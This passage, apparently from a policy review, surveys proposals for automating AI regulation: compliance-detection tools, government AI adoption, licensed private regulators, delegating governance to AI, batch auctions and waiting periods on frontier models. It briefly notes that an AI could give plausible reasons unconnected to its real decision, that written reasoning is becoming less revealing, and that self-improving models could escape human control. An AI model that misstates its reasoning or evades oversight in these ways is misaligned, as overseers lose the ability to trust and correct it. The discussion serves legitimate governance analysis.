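- be available to every regulated firm for at most $10,000 per model
- produce a summary that people could easily review.

O'Keefe and Frazier offer these numbers only as illustrations. Suppose developers submit 200 models, of which the law covers 2. A tool that just met the standard would probably flag both, along with about 2 of the other 198 (198 × 0.01 = 1.98). About half of its flags would be wrong, but experts could examine all four flagged models. The same error rate would be unworkable in market surveillance, where it would produce about 10 million false alerts for every billion innocent events.

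It would be much harder to prove that the tool missed no more than 1% of dangerous models. To show this with 95% confidence, officials would need to test it on about 300 models known to be dangerous without a miss, and in this example only two exist. Building hundreds more would create the danger the law is meant to prevent. O'Keefe and Frazier also point out that someone could use the tool's verdicts to train a model to be better at engineering pathogens.

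A developer could also submit slightly different versions of a dangerous model until the tool missed one. If each version had an independent 1% chance of passing, about 70 attempts would cost $700,000 and give the developer an even chance of success. Similar versions would probably get similar results, so the true odds should be lower, but the regulator would still need to track repeated attempts.

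O'Keefe and Frazier warn that the trigger could bring a rule into force too late if dangerous abilities arrive before the tools to detect them. In a shorter article, *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?* (2026), they reply that AI too weak to automate compliance is probably less dangerous too, at least where the danger depends on general ability. This argument applies less well to a model built specifically for biology. They also concede that their sample text does not force the secretary to make the finding, so an administration that opposed regulation could delay it.

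Lawmakers could add a fixed date on which the rule takes effect even if no tool is ready. O'Keefe and Frazier consider such dates hard to choose because AI progress is unpredictable, but a date used only as a backstop need not be exact. Lawmakers would have to accept that some companies might need to comply without a tool, at greater expense.

They also suggest rewarding firms that use an approved compliance tool, for example with fewer inspections or a presumption that they have obeyed the law. A firm would lose this protection if it gave the tool incomplete or misleading information. TD Bank's case shows why this condition matters, since most of its transaction volume never passed through its software. The regulator would therefore have to check what each firm fed into the tool, which would offset some of the labour the tool was supposed to save.

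### Helping governments keep up

O'Keefe and Frazier also want regulators to automate their own work. A company's AI could ask a regulator's AI whether a plan was legal and get an answer almost immediately. Human officials would not read the company's secrets unless a dispute arose. Regulators could also draft many versions of a rule and use AI to analyse detailed comments on each. A law that let a regulator's AI answer legal questions would need to say whether a wrong answer would bind the regulator.

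Lizka Vaintrob makes a broader case for government use of AI in *The AI Adoption Gap*, published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Vaintrob argues that the US federal government is adopting AI more slowly than private companies. If the gap grows, officials may be unable to respond to dangers from AI, and elected institutions may lose power to groups with better tools. Waiting may also be risky, because it could lead the government to adopt AI hastily in a crisis.

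Adopting AI too hastily is also dangerous, because an agency might install an unsafe system, or someone might manipulate a government's AI to undermine its independence. Vaintrob therefore favours measures that improve both speed and safety, such as hiring technical staff, simplifying purchases and organising government data. If the government still falls behind, teams of outside experts could stand ready to join it in an emergency.

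The main objection is that a government relying on AI companies may hesitate to restrict them. Its purchases would also add to their revenue and could speed up AI development. Vaintrob accepts that dependence is a risk but thinks it would be worse for a government with no expertise of its own, or with only one supplier. Another objection is that governments regulate AI too little because they are unwilling to do more, so better tools would not help. Both objections apply more to buying software than to hiring people. AI regulators also need expertise more urgently than software, since they oversee only a few leading developers.

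### Licensed private regulators

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that governments license private companies to regulate AI. Each government would set the results it wanted, such as a maximum rate of serious accidents. AI developers would have to hire a licensed regulator, which would choose its own rules and technology. The government would oversee these regulators and could withdraw their licences if they failed to achieve those results.

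Private regulators could bring in money and technical skill that governments struggle to attract. They would compete to find cheaper and more effective methods, including automated ones, and could change them faster than a legislature can amend a law. The FCC already approves private companies to run the databases that coordinate sharing of radio spectrum, although the agency writes the rules they apply.

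But developers might choose the most lenient regulator. Credit rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, because the companies that issued securities paid for the ratings. Hadfield and Clark rely on government oversight to prevent this, which works only if the government can tell good regulators from bad ones.

The government could compare private regulators' records on frequent, minor accidents, but it would be much harder to judge how well they prevent rare disasters. If one regulator holds the chance of a disaster to 1% a year and another allows 2%, the first has a 90% chance of a clean record after ten years and the second has an 82% chance. The government would therefore need to inspect their methods directly, which requires much of the expertise it hoped to obtain from them. The small number of leading developers is also a problem, because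 a private regulator that lost one customer might lose a large part of its income.

### Delegating decisions to AI

Caputo's *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) compares AI systems with government agencies. Legislators delegate power to agencies that know more than they do and may not always pursue the goals legislators set. Administrative law, which governs agencies, has developed ways to control them that do not require understanding every technical decision. Caputo argues that similar controls could allow AI to help govern AI.

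People would delegate only specific tasks, with clear instructions, and keep the most important decisions for themselves. The AI would have to follow a set procedure, consider public comments and give its real reasons. For example, an AI could research and propose the level of capability at which a developer must run a full safety evaluation, and an accountable person would accept or reject the proposal. An AI could also decide where to send a company's limited team of safety testers, but large changes would need a person's approval.

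Caputo presents the argument as preliminary and accepts that administrative law does not fit every problem in AI governance. For example, officials can lose their jobs or have to testify under oath, which gives them reasons to behave that an AI system may not have. Human approval may also become a formality if the AI makes more proposals than people can study.

The duty to give reasons raises a harder problem, because an AI could give a good explanation that had little to do with how it reached its decision. Caputo suggests that researchers might eventually verify an AI's reasons more thoroughly than an official's, by examining its internal workings and written reasoning. But AISI's tests suggest that models' written reasoning is becoming less revealing.

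### Who may hold the power to decide

Under the US Constitution, Congress can delegate decisions to an agency only if it provides an "intelligible principle" to guide them. Courts are stricter about private bodies, which generally must work under an agency that has the final say. In 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that FINRA probably could not expel a member firm before the SEC could review the decision. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a telephone subsidy programme that a private company helped to run, because the FCC remained in charge. Hadfield and Clark's private regulators would probably need similar supervision when imposing serious penalties.

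Software may be easier to fit within these rules. In *Regulating by Robot* (2017), Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argue that a machine-learning program, unlike a private company, has no interests of its own to put ahead of the public's. Officials also have to define its goal precisely before it can run, so its instructions are clearer than those many agencies receive from Congress. They conclude that agencies can lawfully use such programs if they do so carefully.

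The argument is weaker for today's AI agents, which often receive their goals in ordinary language and may pursue them in unintended ways. An instruction to "keep dangerous models off the market" leaves far more to the AI's judgment than an instruction to predict which restaurants will fail a hygiene inspection.

### Reasons, appeals and secrecy

When a US agency makes a formal decision, it must explain its reasons and the evidence for them. A court can overturn the decision if the agency ignored an important part of the problem, and will not accept a justification invented afterwards. Coglianese and Lehr think an agency could often meet this duty by explaining what its automated tool is designed to do and showing that it works. That might be enough to defend a general policy, but a developer whose model was wrongly flagged would want to know why the tool flagged it.

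People also have a right to contest a decision that takes away their liberty or property. Courts decide how much of a hearing to give them by weighing what the person could lose, the risk of a mistake, how much further safeguards would reduce that risk, and the burden on the government. In 2017 a federal court in Houston allowed teachers to pursue a claim against their school district, which had rated them with a private company's secret formula. The teachers faced possible dismissal but could not check whether their scores were correct.

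These duties apply mostly to decisions, and much less to the choice of whom to investigate:

| Legal limit | Tool that only selects targets | Tool that decides |
|---|---|---|
| Who may hold the power | Rarely a problem, because officials still decide whether to act | The agency needs legal authority and must supervise any private operator |
| Duty to give reasons | The agency seldom has to explain why it chose a target | The agency must explain the result and the evidence |
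| Right to contest | Begins when the agency brings a case | Applies to the tool's decision |
| Secrecy | The agency can usually keep its method secret | The person affected must learn enough to challenge the result |

The SEC's insider-trading tools fall in the middle column, since staff had to investigate and prove each case by other means. A tool that decided whether a developer could export a model would fall in the last column. Some limits apply to both kinds. For example, an agency may not select targets by race, even if race improves the tool's predictions.

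A selection tool can also decide cases in practice. If staff investigate every firm with a high score and no others, the score determines who escapes scrutiny. In *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State* (2020), David Engstrom and Daniel Ho argue that the usual forms of legal review are poorly suited to such tools. Courts see individual cases, usually long after the agency has built the software, and may never hear from the people a biased tool protected.

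Secrecy makes a flawed detection tool harder to correct. An agency has good reason to hide its method, since offenders could otherwise learn to avoid detection. But outsiders then cannot check whether the tool is accurate or fair. The random samples of hand-decided cases that Engstrom and Ho recommend can reveal errors without disclosing the method. The agency could also let a judge or an independent auditor examine the software in private.

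In emergencies, US courts often let agencies act first and hear objections afterwards, as when inspectors destroy spoiled food. A short automatic pause is therefore easier to defend than an automatic ban, provided the company soon gets a hearing. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights similarly requires EU institutions to hear a person before taking a measure that would harm them, and to give reasons for their decisions, so the AI Office could not justify restricting a model by citing only a program's output.

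### Trading in batches

A regulator could remove the industry's reasons for speed instead of speeding up its own oversight. Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim propose this for stock markets in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015).

Exchanges normally process orders one at a time, in the order they arrive. When E-Mini futures rise in Chicago, funds in New York that track the same index should rise too. For a few milliseconds, market makers' old offers to sell those funds are too cheap. Each market maker tries to cancel its offer while many rivals race to accept it. Market makers often lose the race, so they charge all investors slightly more to cover their losses. Budish, Cramton and Shim found that as traders spent heavily on speed, the typical length of these opportunities fell from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the profit from each stayed about the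 same.

In a frequent batch auction, the exchange would collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then match them all at one price. Suppose these orders arrive during one interval:

| Buyers | Sellers |
|---|---|
| 300 shares at up to $10.03 | 200 shares at $9.99 or more |
| 200 shares at up to $10.01 | 300 shares at $10.01 or more |

At $10.01, buyers want 500 shares and sellers offer 500, so the exchange matches them all at that price. It makes no difference who sent an order first. Traders who spot an outdated offer have to outbid one another for it, which moves the price towards its correct level and benefits the market maker.

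A trader who is 0.1 milliseconds faster than a rival benefits from that speed only if news arrives in a particular 0.1-millisecond window near the end of the interval. With intervals of 100 milliseconds, that happens 0.1% of the time. Differences between brokers' clocks would also matter less to regulators' investigators, because the order of events within an interval would no longer affect who got the trade.

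Exchanges have little incentive to adopt the design, because they earn money by selling faster connections and data. An exchange that adopted it alone might also lose traders to competitors. Taiwan's stock exchange long matched orders in batches, most recently every five seconds, but switched to continuous trading in 2020. Batches of a tenth of a second would still be much too fast for people to supervise, so the design would make speed less valuable but would still need automated oversight.

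### A waiting period for AI

AI companies are in a slower race, in which each model can help build the next. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed in November with an outline for US legislation that includes risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies and a speed limit. Under the speed limit, a company that develops a significantly more capable model would have to wait, initially for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to make future models more capable. A government agency could extend the wait substantially. The aim is to prevent a chain of AI models from building their own successors without human understanding or control. Amodei rejects a complete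 pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company has also delayed the main training of its next model until at least January.

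*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates how much time such waits would gain. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development.

| Length of wait | Delay before AI can fully automate AI research | Delay before AI can automate nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

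These are the middle values of very uncertain forecasts. The estimate for the longer wait also generously assumes that the wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. Lifland calls waiting periods promising but wants longer ones, and would prefer to limit the computing power that companies use for AI research. Lifland argues that making AI safe will take many years of slower progress. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so the two countries would probably have to agree to slow down together.

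Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks Anthropic should stop instead of pacing the frontier. He supposes that six more generations of its models would follow once AI began to improve itself, and a 14-day wait for each would add up to only 84 days. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

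Other critics distrust the source of the plan. Karpf (2026) responded to the September essay in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asking whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself and noting that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. In early November, ABC News reported in *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had already objected that a different bill drafted by Anthropic would eventually cover much smaller companies, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Terry (2026) describes a "chilly reception outside Anthropic" for the November proposals in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, although Lotz reports that OpenAI also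 called for safeguards.

The wait, about 9 to 13 weeks, might also be too short for outside reviewers. METR's reviews of the risks from Anthropic's July models took longer than that to appear. Evaluators who already worked inside the company could start sooner. Enforcing the rule would also require them, because outsiders cannot see a company using a model in its own research. Someone would have to decide which models were "significantly" more capable, and whether an engineer who used one to fix ordinary software was helping to build its successor.

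A waiting period also discourages racing less than a batch auction does. The auction treats all orders in an interval as simultaneous, so traders gain nothing by submitting theirs first. If every AI company waits 90 days, the one that finishes its model first still gets to use it first, so companies would have almost as much reason to hurry as before. The wait does give people more time to examine each model.
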